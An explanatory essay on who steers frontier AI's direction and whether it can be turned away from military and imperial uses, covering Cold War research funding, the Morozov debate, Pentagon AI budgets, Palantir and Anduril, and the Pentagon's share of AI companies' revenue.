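# Who sets the direction of frontier AI, and whether it can be turned away from military and imperial uses

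## What it means to set or change the direction of AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models of the day. The term also covers the few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The direction of AI means the capabilities, products and customers that research and investment are aimed at. Investors, company managers, governments and armed forces all help choose that direction. Employees, researchers and campaigners sometimes do too, and some of them want to turn frontier AI away from war, surveillance and domination abroad. Their opponents argue that soldiers who defend a democracy need the best tools its companies can make, and that rival states will not hold back. Much of the dispute concerns one customer, the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

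### Direction and pace

The direction of AI is different from its speed, though public debate often conflates the two. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) illustrates the difference with cars, which engineers can design around a combustion engine, a steam engine or an electric motor. Direction is a matter of which design gets funded, rather than how fast cars improve. The paper also argues that keeping several designs alive may be worthwhile while their risks are unknown, and that private firms may have less reason to do so than other researchers. Direction also includes what the technology is used for and who buys it. The same electric van can deliver bread or carry riot police, and most disputes over military AI are about how the technology is used.

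Economists disagree about how freely anyone can choose the direction of AI. The theory of directed technical change holds that prices, market size and policy determine which kinds of technology people invent. Daron Acemoglu, the economist most associated with the theory, also argues that powerful companies have wide discretion over the main directions technology takes. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, the economist Joshua Gans calls that argument controversial, although he has made a similar one himself.

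Some arguments concern the pace of AI development rather than its direction. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a society that learns about a risky technology partly by developing it and partly by waiting. Restraint now preserves the option of halting later if what the society learns in the meantime is unfavorable, but waiting also has drawbacks. The Pentagon's top AI officer rejected calls for a slowdown, saying "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", as Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Neither position settles what AI is used for, since a government could halt the training of new models and still connect existing ones to targeting software.

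Faster progress can change the direction of AI without anyone choosing the change. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that if AI speeds up AI research, some capabilities may advance faster than others, and that the order in which technologies arrive can matter a good deal.

### Building, adapting and deploying a general model

Choices about a model's direction can be made at different stages of its development, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. In pre-training, developers train a model on huge amounts of text, images and other data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but no specific purpose. In post-training, engineers refine the model by training it on examples from one field, such as radiology, or by rewarding the answers they want. They then integrate it into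 a system with an interface, filters and links to other software, and deploy that system to users. Different organisations sometimes carry out different stages, so the company that built a model may have little involvement in the product a soldier uses.

Adapting a general AI model for military customers can take fairly little change. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes versions of Claude that handle intelligence documents better and refuse less often when given classified material. The company also planned prototypes fine-tuned on Defense Department data. Outsiders can make similar changes without a defence ministry's help. For *SALUTE* (2026), researchers at Korea University adapted a language model using published US military doctrine, government documents and a decade of defence news, through further pre-training, supervised examples and preference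 training. The model did well on questions about doctrine and defence news and was still competitive as a general model. These questions tested its knowledge and don't show how it would perform in battle.

This is why "military AI" is hard to separate from civilian AI. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) uses the term distinguishability for how easily other states can tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones, and argues that general models make it much easier to move from one to the other. A model that can summarise insurance claims can also summarise intercepted messages. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) examined whether Microsoft's Azure, an ordinary commercial cloud service, could be used to build military applications, and concluded that language models' ability to summarise and generate text directly supports many of them. Meta's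 Llama, a civilian model that others can download and modify, has been adapted for two rival militaries. According to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025), the US start-up Scale AI used it to build Defense Llama for American defence users, while Chinese developers used it to build ChatBIT for open-source intelligence and military communication.

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) suggest in *Mind the Gap* that it may be necessary to keep military AI entirely separate from commercial models. They argue that commercial models carry personal data from their training into military systems, where it can feed surveillance and target lists, and give enemies new ways to attack those systems. Separation is technically possible. They note that narrow models built for one military purpose can do that job better, and that Gospel and Lavender, Israeli systems used in targeting in Gaza, are not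 general-purpose models. But separation would deprive armies of the general abilities they are buying. It would also leave them free to build as much dedicated military AI as they liked, so it addresses concerns about data leaks and security better than objections to war.

### From paperwork to weapons

Military use covers any use by or for armed forces, and much of it resembles ordinary office work. Pentagon staff reach commercial chatbots through a portal called GenAI.mil. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes a version of ChatGPT there for unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration, including filling out travel forms. Officials have also boasted of using AI to produce reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*).

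Logistics is closer to the fighting than it sounds. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes a tool that does not yet exist, which would plan ammunition resupply for artillery units. The paper argues that such a tool is needed because AI has made the guns so responsive that they will quickly run out of shells. Intelligence work is next in the range of uses, and Anthropic offers its Claude Gov models for it, including for threat assessment.

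The main American example in targeting is the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that gathers intelligence and helps commanders act on it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that with Maven, 20 people in an Army corps in 2022 did targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the system helped US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war on Iran, and the count reached 13,000 within a month. These figures measure output, not how many of the targets were the right ones, and Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. The case for such systems is partly that people make serious mistakes without them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite the NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade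 in 1999 and the American strike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, which large human staffs failed to prevent.

Autonomous weapons are at the far end. The Pentagon's directive, quoted in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, defines these as weapons that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that international forums have no agreed definition, and that the American one depends mainly on the operator's role rather than the machine's sophistication. By that test, Maven is not an autonomous weapon as long as an officer approves each strike, however little time the officer has. Drones that choose their own targets would qualify, and McAuliffe (2026) says in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that the war is pushing armies towards them.

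A single product can expand to cover more of this range. Croxton (2026) reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" of the military's data-analysis systems. A company that agrees to help with analysis but refuses to help with targeting may find that the same software does both.

### What "imperial use" means

Critics call it imperial use when someone uses AI, or control over its supply, to dominate or extract from people outside their own political community. Karen Hao, the journalist who wrote *Empire of AI*, did much to popularise the comparison with empire. She traces it, in Tech Policy Press's *Decolonizing the Future*, to reporting she began in 2019, when she kept finding companies with what she calls a "colonial or imperial mindset".

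Military and imperial uses of AI overlap, but they are not the same. Ukraine uses battlefield AI against an invader. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, discusses how a country at war should weigh ethics against survival. However that question is answered, defending one's own territory does not fit the definition of imperial use. A civilian business arrangement might fit it if it left a poorer country unable to refuse the terms.

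Some people question or reject the word "empire". Science News's *Does the AI industry operate like a modern colonial empire?* praises Hao's book but still poses the comparison as a question. *Stetson's review of Empire of AI*, a reader's review, denies that the AI boom is any form of colonialism, and a commenter there adds that Hao's complaints apply to capitalism in general. Readers' comments are weak evidence of anything beyond the disagreement itself, but the commenter's point is fair. If every unequal trade counts as empire, the word no longer tells us anything specific about AI. Anyone who applies it to a particular case needs to show who dominates whom, and how.

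### The means of setting direction

People set or change the direction of AI mainly through six means. Investment comes first because it determines which models get built. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue, in MIT Sloan's summary, that the US government has put less money into partnerships for innovation while Silicon Valley's companies have gained power over the direction of research. Acemoglu also doubts that the market is a good guide, because much of the benefit of an innovation goes to people other than the innovator, so investors seeking profit will pass over some of the most useful work.

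Purchasing mostly affects the later stages, adaptation and deployment. Anthropic, for example, built Claude Gov using feedback from its government customers. Contract terms also affect deployment. A company's usage policy sets out what customers may do with its models, but an any-lawful-use standard lets the government do anything the law permits, even if the policy forbids it. The Pentagon has demanded this standard, as Vincent reported.

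Law can forbid, permit or require particular actions. American export controls, for example, restrict who may buy advanced chips. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and to review it every year. The update could tighten or loosen the rules.

Controlling the supply of chips and data gives more power over pre-training than over adaptation. Pre-training needs so much of both that whoever can cut off the supply can stop a new frontier model. Adaptation needs far less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes distillation, in which developers train a smaller "student" model on a stronger model's outputs, and notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Armies also hold data that no AI company has. The main obstacle to the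 supply and air-planning tools in *Beyond Targeting* is getting information out of individual units' spreadsheets and PowerPoint slides, which only the military can open.

Employees have leverage because post-training still takes a great deal of human work and few people can do the hardest parts. Synthetic data, which software generates, is reducing the need for some of that work, so their leverage may shrink.

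Ideas are the hardest of the six to measure. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) blames accelerationism, the belief that speeding up technology is the way to solve modern problems, for influencing how companies develop AI. That may be right, but a firm that wants fewer rules would find the belief convenient even if nobody there held it. Official encouragement is easier to see. In a message published by Joint Base San Antonio, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told all its staff that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day".

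### Four ways an attempt can end

Redirection is a lasting change in what people build or what they use it for, so a change of supplier alone does not count. An attempt to redirect AI can end in four ways: the use stops, it moves to another supplier, it continues under limits, or someone builds a different technology instead.

In an invented case, a company called Larkfield sells a general-purpose model to an army occupying a neighbouring country's border province. A contractor has connected the model to phone records and drone video, and every morning the system drafts a list of 200 people for soldiers to detain. Four hundred Larkfield engineers sign a letter demanding that the company end the work.

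Suppose first that the army closes the programme and no other software takes its place. Soldiers may go on detaining people from lists that officers write by hand, so the province may be little better off, but the army has stopped using AI for this. Confirming that would require evidence of what the army does, not just a press release from Larkfield.

Suppose instead that Larkfield lets the contract lapse, and within four months the contractor has connected a rival's model and the lists resume. The engineers no longer take part, and the army has lost some time and perhaps some quality. If enough suppliers refused, these setbacks could add up to a stop. But a single refusal doesn't change the direction of AI when a rival is willing to step in. This outcome, called displacement, is likely wherever several companies sell general-purpose models of similar quality.

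In a third version, Larkfield stays and negotiates. The new contract bars the use of phone records from people who are not under suspicion and requires an officer to confirm each name from a second source. If the daily list falls from 200 names to 40, the limits have changed how the army uses the system. If the army never relied on those records and its officers confirm names by clicking a button, the new contract has not changed the practice. Somebody has to be able to check whether the practice has changed, and that is difficult when the system runs on a classified network that Larkfield cannot monitor.

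Finally, Larkfield might move the engineers and the money to a model that finds landmines in drone video and is trained without personal data. That would be a different technology and a change of direction for Larkfield. It would change the army's direction only if the mine detector replaced the detention lists rather than being added to them.

A real case can pass through several of these outcomes. Larkfield might withdraw in March, a rival might replace it in July, and a court might impose limits the following year, so a verdict should state the date it applies to. It should also identify the cause, since the army might have closed the programme because the occupation was ending anyway. None of the four outcomes is good or bad in itself. If Larkfield's customer were defending its own province against an invader, and the lists named the invader's saboteurs, the engineers' success could lead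 to the deaths of people who live there.

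## Cold War funding of AI research and the dispute over its legacy

During the Cold War, the US armed forces paid for much of the early research on AI. People still disagree about how much that money shaped the field. If the sponsors decided what AI became, its military uses may have been built into the field from the start and be hard to remove. If researchers mostly followed their own interests, AI's origins matter less than its present owners and customers.

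### What the military paid for

In the 1950s the Defense Department paid for a third of all research and development in American industry, according to Physics Today's *Cold War science*. AI research began within this system of military funding. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) found that most federal support for AI came from defence bodies, mainly the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research. Civilian agencies such as NASA and the National Institutes of Health supported AI that suited their own missions. The National Research Council also reports that the federal government provided the vast majority of universities' funding for computing research, so they had few alternatives.

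An early product of Cold War funding was the General Problem Solver, which Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw wrote in 1957 with support from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that had begun as an Air Force project. The program used means-ends analysis, which meant comparing the present state of a problem with the goal, picking out a difference between them, and looking for an operation that would reduce it. If the program could not yet apply that operation, it made the missing condition a smaller goal and worked on that first. For example, a traveller who needs to reach an airport could reduce the distance by driving, but if the car has no petrol, finding some becomes the smaller goal. Evgeny Morozov, who writes on technology and politics, points out in Boston Review (2024) that the method worked best with clear goals, fixed rules and many chances to try again. Wars, unlike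 logic puzzles, generally lack these conditions.

Frank Rosenblatt developed the Perceptron, an early neural network, with Navy money. Neural networks learn to recognise patterns from examples instead of following rules written by people, and today's language models descend from this line of work. Morozov notes that one of the uses people envisioned for the Perceptron was searching satellite images for enemy targets, so the idea of using neural networks for targeting dates from their early years.

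DARPA, then called ARPA, became a major sponsor of AI research in 1963. *A Protean Technology*, Everett's article for the agency's sixtieth anniversary, starts the agency's AI history with J. C. R. Licklider, the official who funded MIT's Project on Machine-Aided Cognition that year. The first grant was roughly $2 million, and much of it went to time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", started his Stanford laboratory with ARPA support the same year, according to KubeDojo's *The Cold War Blank Check*.

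McCarthy was open about why this arrangement suited him. He later wrote that AI would have grown much more slowly if its advocates had needed to persuade the physicists, biologists and psychologists on the advisory committees of the National Science Foundation, the civilian research funder. Instead, he wrote, "the scientific establishment was only minimally, if at all, consulted." This is good evidence that military money let AI researchers bypass the judgement of other scientists, but weaker evidence that the military told McCarthy what to work on.

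In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding research that had no direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function. Congress loosened the wording a year later. The law was meant to separate universities from the military, but Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, thinks it backfired by pushing ARPA away from open-ended work on networks and personal computing and towards weapons performance. She also cites Licklider's 1979 warning that corporate monopolies would dominate computing if the government abandoned networking. Licklider was defending a programme he had run, so his warning isn't neutral evidence.

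The aims of the Strategic Computing Initiative were much more explicit. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) puts its cost at an extra $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. DARPA planned to achieve machine intelligence by advancing chips, computer architecture and AI software together. It chose to demonstrate the technology with a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy. The programme produced useful computing research but no machine intelligence, and *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020) presents it as a warning to today's military planners. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility campaigned against the programme in the same decade that other scientists boycotted research for the "Star Wars" missile shield.

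### Morozov's counterfactual

In his essay *The AI We Deserve*, Morozov uses this history to ask what computing might have become without the Cold War. He begins by criticizing two groups, which he calls realists and refuseniks, for treating the AI that exists as the only AI there could have been. The realists accept that AI is here to stay and want to make it more democratic, for example through open-source models or public alternatives to commercial services. The refuseniks think its military and colonial origins have tainted it beyond repair.

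Morozov then argues that early AI copied the kind of thinking its sponsors valued. The General Problem Solver and the Perceptron both needed a defined goal, and so did the clerks and administrators in the governments, companies and armed forces that backed the research. Simon tried to build a science of public administration in the 1940s before turning to a science of intelligence. Morozov calls these sponsors the "Efficiency Lobby" and writes that they knew what they wanted from computers, while no "Humanity Lobby" of citizens or social movements was asking for anything else.

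Money is only part of this explanation. Morozov sees a deeper reason in cybernetics, the study of feedback in machines and living things, which gave AI researchers the idea that a computer could pursue a goal much as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. This concedes a lot, because if researchers got their picture of intelligence from cybernetics, a civilian sponsor might have paid for much the same programs. But the military may have influenced the ideas earlier. At a panel in May 2026, published as Boston Review's *Artificial Reason*, the computer scientist Benjamin Recht traced optimisation and game theory to engineers and mathematicians who had worked in planning offices during the Second World War and found the decisions there too ad hoc.

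Morozov asks what more democratic and less militaristic research computer scientists might have done if someone had shielded them from the Cold War. He looks for an answer in an essay by Hans Otto Storm, a radio engineer and novelist who died in 1941. Storm contrasted design, which starts with a goal and then selects materials, with what he called eolithism. His example is a Stone Age man strolling through a field of stones who notices one that would make a good spearhead, and only then thinks of making a spear. Morozov calls the broader ability to discover purposes in this way "ecological reason". He doesn't think a machine can have it, because it depends on a person's own life and projects, but he thinks computers could help people exercise it.

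Most of Morozov's historical alternatives come from Latin America in the early 1970s. In Chile, Salvador Allende's government commissioned Project Cybersyn to give workers who had become managers the statistics and displays they needed to run key industries and debate alternatives. In Argentina, scientists at the Bariloche Foundation used computers to challenge the idea that poor countries must make sacrifices to save rich ones, and Oscar Varsavsky proposed using them to compare different styles of national development. Morozov also describes an American failure, a privately funded laboratory that technologists with ties to MIT set up in the late 1960s after reading Storm, but without a political programme. Nicholas Negroponte, who knew its founders, carried some of their ideas into the MIT Media Lab, which was funded by corporations and the Pentagon and where playfulness became a selling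 point for gadgets. Morozov concludes that a radical political project has to come before a different technology.

These cases show that people could use computers for other purposes. They are weaker evidence of what AI itself would have become, since Cybersyn and the Argentine models were tools for planning and debate, not attempts to build machines that think. The 1973 coup also ended Cybersyn before anyone could learn how well it would have worked. In *The AI We Deserve*, a former teaching assistant of the computer scientist Terry Winograd, writing as ruth, asks why AI didn't take another path if it could have. She thinks Morozov risks romanticising the alternatives without explaining why they failed. Morozov would answer that the Efficiency Lobby had the money and the power, but that doesn't show whether the alternatives would have succeeded with equal backing.

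Morozov also accepts that the technology has changed since the Cold War. He built a language-learning app with ChatGPT in less than an afternoon, and he describes today's models as open-ended tools with no built-in purpose, closer to a market than to a bureaucracy. He mainly objects to companies that treat people as customers and profit from every query. In later work he goes further and argues that AI's uses will emerge only through experiment. *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, in The Ideas Letter, contrasts this view with having people agree on purposes collectively. The Cold War therefore helps explain how the field began, but it is a fairly weak explanation of what a current model can be used for.

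### How free the researchers were

The best-known defence of the early laboratories comes from one of their critics, Philip Agre, who took his doctorate at MIT's AI laboratory in 1988 and later became a social scientist. In a 1997 essay, which Morozov quotes, he wrote that if AI had been a servant of the military, it had "enjoyed a wildly indulgent master". A foundation that existed to support military research paid for his first five years of graduate study, and it knowingly gave fellowships to students who opposed militarism. Agre spent months reading philosophy and literary theory on a salary from that foundation and later from ARPA.

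Morozov asks in reply why, if researchers had so much freedom, they produced so little that was subversive. Agre's explanation was that the laboratories and their sponsors both already saw the world as one large technical system that experts could analyse and control. Sponsors rarely had to give orders because the researchers they chose tended to work on suitable problems anyway. Such influence leaves few traces in the archives, so it is hard to prove or rule out.

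In *Trust Issues*, one of the replies Boston Review published with the essay, Schneier and Sanders (2024) doubt that the military's early influence lasted. They compare AI with the internet, which began as a way to connect incompatible Defense Department networks and later became an academic tool and then a marketplace. The military probably shaped AI even less, they argue, because early AI did not work. Funders lost interest several times, and money was scarce for years. They think venture capitalists shape modern AI, and they see nothing wrong with building machines to solve problems. Their remedy is publicly accountable models, and they cite BLOOM, from an international research collaboration, and SEA-LION, from Singapore's government, as early examples. In *AI's Walking Dog*, the musician Brian Eno also worries more about who owns AI than about the technology.

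The funding droughts only partly help Schneier and Sanders's case. A field that shrinks whenever its sponsors lose interest depends heavily on them, even if they never choose its methods. And a change of owner doesn't remove the military as a customer, as the Pentagon's use of commercial chatbots shows. But Schneier and Sanders are persuasive on the narrower point that AI's origins don't determine its later uses.

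Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak, who lead the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, see more continuity. They argue in their reply that a few companies built the current field around the belief that bigger models are better, which favours whoever owns the most data and computing power. They say the Strategic Computing Initiative depended on the same two resources and ended when officials realised that success would require endlessly scaling both. The comparison has some merit, but DARPA went on to fund high-performance computing, so it gave up on machine intelligence more readily than on scale. West and Kak also warn that many proposals for public AI lean towards defence, such as calls for a "Manhattan Project for AI". Replacing corporate money with public money could therefore increase military influence.

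Winograd worked on language processing before turning in the 1980s to designing tools that support people. He is less interested in where AI might have gone than in what can change now. His reply to Morozov proposes care as the missing value, arguing that a playful machine can be as indifferent to people as an efficient one. He also doubts that today's governments would control AI better than corporations do. A year later, in the talk *What's up with AI*, Winograd (2025) listed surveillance and the "depersonalization of violence" among the problems he thinks speculation about AI's far future has obscured.

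Winograd's model for a better approach is Douglas Engelbart, who wanted computers to augment human intelligence. Tang notes that Licklider's office at ARPA, a defence agency, also funded Engelbart's research centre. The same sponsor paid for machines meant to imitate people and for machines meant to help them, so military funding alone cannot explain why AI researchers chose imitation. Winograd's own career shows how little control inventors may have over what comes of their work. His student Larry Page later founded Google, which ruth describes as a company that promised to enhance human knowledge and became a powerful machine for extracting data.

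### What would prove that money bent a science

Historians of physics have had this argument for decades, with better figures. Paul Forman calculated in 1987 that the military supplied 96 percent of the money for academic physics research in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954, numbers that Kaiser (2020) presents to MIT students in *Cold War Classroom*. Forman concluded that physicists had only an illusion of autonomy, because they felt free to choose their own problems but military needs had changed the field they were choosing from. Daniel Kevles, looking at the same period, disagreed. He doubted that military money had led physicists away from some truer physics, and he treated them as active partners in building the system that funded them. Berfrois describes historians as still arguing sharply over what Forman called the "distorting" effects of military funding.

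The share of research that the military funded doesn't show how much it steered the work. A sponsor that pays for nearly everything has enormous power to steer, but it may also approve almost anything that good scientists propose. The Office of Naval Research seems to have been permissive on a large scale, since half of its research and development money went to nonmilitary research, mostly at universities, according to Physics Today.

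Labels such as "nonmilitary" and "basic" need checking, however. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, read the Defense Department's calls for AI research proposals from 2007 to 2023. They argue that calls for basic research still drew academics into plans for fighting wars, while the label sheltered researchers from moral questions about their work. They studied what the department asked for, so their evidence is better for judging its intentions than for judging what the scientists would otherwise have done.

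A more direct method is to trace a line of research back to a military problem. The historian Benjamin Wilson did this for nonlinear optics, the study of how intense light changes the behaviour of the materials it passes through. According to Physics Today, he argues that the field grew out of hopes in the early 1960s of shooting down missiles with lasers. Stuart Leslie's 1993 book on MIT and Stanford does something similar for institutions, describing how the armed forces set up whole laboratories under university management, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory for air defence. In many disciplines, Leslie wrote in a passage quoted by *Science policy and the Cold War* (2017), "the military set the paradigm for postwar American science."

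To learn what research the money displaced, historians need to compare similar laboratories with different sponsors, or one laboratory before and after its sponsor changed the rules, because even a well-documented origin doesn't show this. The Mansfield Amendment could provide such a test for AI. A historian could list the projects at ARPA-funded laboratories in the years around 1969 and check whether their subjects shifted more than those at laboratories with civilian money. Tang's account predicts a shift towards weapons. If researchers instead worked on whatever they liked, little would have changed except the wording of their grant applications.

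Kevles's objection would still apply even if the evidence were clear. Claiming that funding distorted a science requires saying what its proper course was, and historians have no agreed way to do that. The question of who set the direction of AI is easier to answer, because it only requires showing that different funding would have led to different research.

### Computer vision and surveillance patents

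A 2025 study in *Nature* traced research forward to the inventions that drew on it. Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They collected more than 19,000 research papers from a long-running conference and more than 23,000 patents, according to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*. They linked the two through citations, since a patent that cites a paper suggests that the inventor drew on the research.

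The team then read a random sample of 100 papers and 100 citing patents and recorded what kind of data each was designed to extract. Nature Asia (2025) reports that 90 percent of the papers and 86 percent of the patents extracted data about people. Sampling error could shift either figure by six or seven percentage points, which is too little to overturn the finding that most of this work concerns people. The wording often obscured this, with some papers referring to people as "objects". Lindsay Clark reported for The Register that, across the larger collection, the number of papers linked to surveillance-enabling patents rose more than fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s.

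These figures measure different things. Data about people is a broader category than surveillance. A car that brakes for pedestrians has to detect people, and so does software that checks how a patient walks after a stroke. Such tools could support surveillance, which is part of the researchers' concern, but the 90 percent figure doesn't show how many of the papers were used to spy on people. The fivefold rise is in a count, which would have grown even if the proportion linked to surveillance had stayed the same, because computer vision grew enormously over those decades.

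In passages quoted by Briefly, the study says that corporations, armed forces and police have "huge influence over AI systems". Jathan Sadowski, in a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, says it reveals close ties between academic research and surveillance by the military, police and companies. The patents are good evidence of those ties, but they do not show that the funders caused them. A citation shows that an inventor found a paper useful, perhaps ten years after it was written, but not who paid for the paper or what its author would have studied with other money. Computer scientists also had plenty of civilian reasons to study images of people, who appear in many photographs and matter to the makers of phones, cars and films.

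To find the funders' effect, researchers would need to match each paper with its sponsors and compare work on similar problems under different sponsors. They could also look for a sudden change in what police or armies bought and see whether research followed, which is how economists test theories of directed technical change. Patent counts could also miss much of the military use, because they leave out classified systems and software that an agency builds for itself without patenting.

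## Military money, commercial money and company influence in American AI

Military money paid for much of early AI research, but most of the companies that train frontier models now earn far more from civilian customers than the Pentagon is known to pay them. Budget and revenue figures suggest that military demand still decides what a few specialist defence companies build, but they don't support the same conclusion about most frontier companies. The government can still put pressure on these companies in ways other than buying from them, and they can also put pressure on the government.

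### What the Pentagon spends on AI

Nobody outside the government knows how much the Pentagon spends on AI in total. In *The Business of Military AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, Toh and Ayoub (2026) tried to piece together the amount from budget documents, procurement records and interviews with experts. The largest annual figure they give is the $13.4 billion that the Pentagon requested for "autonomy and autonomous systems" in fiscal year 2026. This is an awkward measure of AI spending because it covers whole drones, including ones that people fly remotely, but leaves out AI for forecasting repairs, running offices and analysing surveillance. It is about seven times the $1.8 billion a year that the Pentagon requested for AI itself in 2024 and 2025, but much of the difference comes from counting other things.

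Contract announcements can mislead too, because they usually give a ceiling, the most the government could spend. The Army's 2025 agreement with the software company Palantir has a ceiling of $10 billion over ten years, but Toh and Ayoub found only $71 million committed under it so far. Across the whole government, the gap is smaller but still large. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, collected contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mention AI. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion under them, against a potential value of $91.8 billion. The Pentagon accounted for 98.9 percent of that potential value. This keyword search misses contracts that don't mention AI and counts the full value of contracts in which AI is only a small part.

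An unknown amount of additional AI spending is secret. Agencies with intelligence missions may classify some or all of theirs, and the military keeps its inventories of AI systems secret. Toh and Ayoub couldn't find a public procurement record for Titan, a Palantir system that turns battlefield data into intelligence for soldiers, although the press had reported the award. Procurement records can also omit a model that reaches the military inside another company's product. Companies own many of these systems, and the Pentagon itself may lack the data to check how well they work.

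The latest request, in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), is much larger, at $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy". Of this, $53.6 billion is for drones, mostly to buy them, supply them in the field and defend against enemy drones. Only $4.5 billion is for the software and testing that would let autonomous systems work together. Another $46 billion would pay for AI infrastructure, including government-owned computing centres.

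All of the $102.5 billion is in a part of the budget that depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. Breaking Defense (2026) called this a bet. The Pentagon's autonomous warfare group received $225.9 million for 2026, according to Task & Purpose. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) points out that raising that to more than $50 billion would apparently be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office, so Congress is likely to look at it closely.

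### Palantir and Anduril

Two companies do fit the claim that military demand drives AI. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, started Palantir after the September 11 attacks in 2001, on the idea that software for catching fraud could also find terrorists. Its Foundry software combines an organisation's scattered data, and Gotham helps military and intelligence customers use that data to identify targets and choose forces and weapons. Palantir also built a system that US immigration authorities use to find people to detain and deport.

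Palmer Luckey and other technology entrepreneurs founded Anduril in 2017. Its early work included surveillance towers on the Mexican border, which detect and track people with computer vision and report to agents through software called Lattice. Anduril now sells drones and munitions that use the same software.

Toh and Ayoub calculated Anduril's and Palantir's growth from procurement data. Among the 100 contractors with the highest defence revenue in 2025, Anduril had the highest median annual growth since 2016, at 143 percent, and Palantir had the fifth highest, at 54 percent. Each had also far outgrown the 20 contractors closest to it in size in the year it first passed $10 million in defence revenue. These comparisons make the two companies' growth look somewhat more impressive than it is, because Anduril started from almost nothing and a company chosen for its success will have done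 better than others that began at the same size.

Palantir and Anduril are still small by the standards of the arms industry. In fiscal year 2025 Palantir had $903 million in defence revenue and Anduril $912 million, while Lockheed Martin, the largest contractor, had $76 billion. Hartung and Semler found in *Profits of War* that five traditional contractors received $771 billion from the Pentagon between 2020 and 2024, with $313 billion of it going to Lockheed. Investors are betting that Palantir and Anduril will not stay small. In February 2026 they valued Palantir at $324 billion, more than most of those five contractors, and a funding round that year valued Anduril at $60 billion.

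Palantir earned $2.4 billion from governments in 2025, or 53.7 percent of its revenue, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir*, an analysis by the consultancy TBR. That implies total revenue of about $4.5 billion, of which the Pentagon's $903 million would be about a fifth. That share is approximate because the federal fiscal year ends in September and procurement records follow different rules from company accounts. Still, a customer of that size can shape what Palantir builds.

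Palantir's main products organise a customer's data and connect it to AI models, which can come from other companies. Anthropic's Claude, for example, reached the military through Palantir's and Amazon's systems. This is one reason military buying affects the adaptation and deployment of models more than their pre-training.

### The Pentagon's share of a frontier company's revenue

Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon announced an agreement with the company to develop prototypes, with a ceiling of $200 million over two years. If the Pentagon paid the full amount in equal quarterly instalments, each would be $25 million, or about 0.15 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

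The estimate is probably too high for the contract itself, because the government often spends less than the ceiling and broke with Anthropic in early 2026. It therefore shows how much a contract of that size would matter now, rather than what Anthropic received that quarter. The share would have been larger in 2025, when the company was much smaller. The estimate also leaves out sales to intelligence agencies and sales through Palantir and Amazon, but even if those had been ten times as large as the contract, the military would have supplied less than 2 percent of revenue.

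The answer would be different for xAI, which now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. Toh and Ayoub describe SpaceX as the youngest of the Pentagon's 40 largest contractors and attribute its place among them mainly to its satellite work.

The money for the chips and data centres on which developers train frontier models comes overwhelmingly from investors and civilian customers. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). It expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year. Denford and colleagues cite a projection of $2.52 trillion in worldwide AI spending for 2026, nearly 190 times the Pentagon's autonomy request for that year.

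The 2027 request would narrow the gap. If Congress approved the $46 billion for AI infrastructure, the Pentagon's spending on computing that year would be more than two-fifths of Anthropic's average annual commitment. The Pentagon would then be an important customer for chip makers and data-centre builders. It could also depend less on private clouds, since the plan includes a computing core for training models.

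### Why a small customer can still matter

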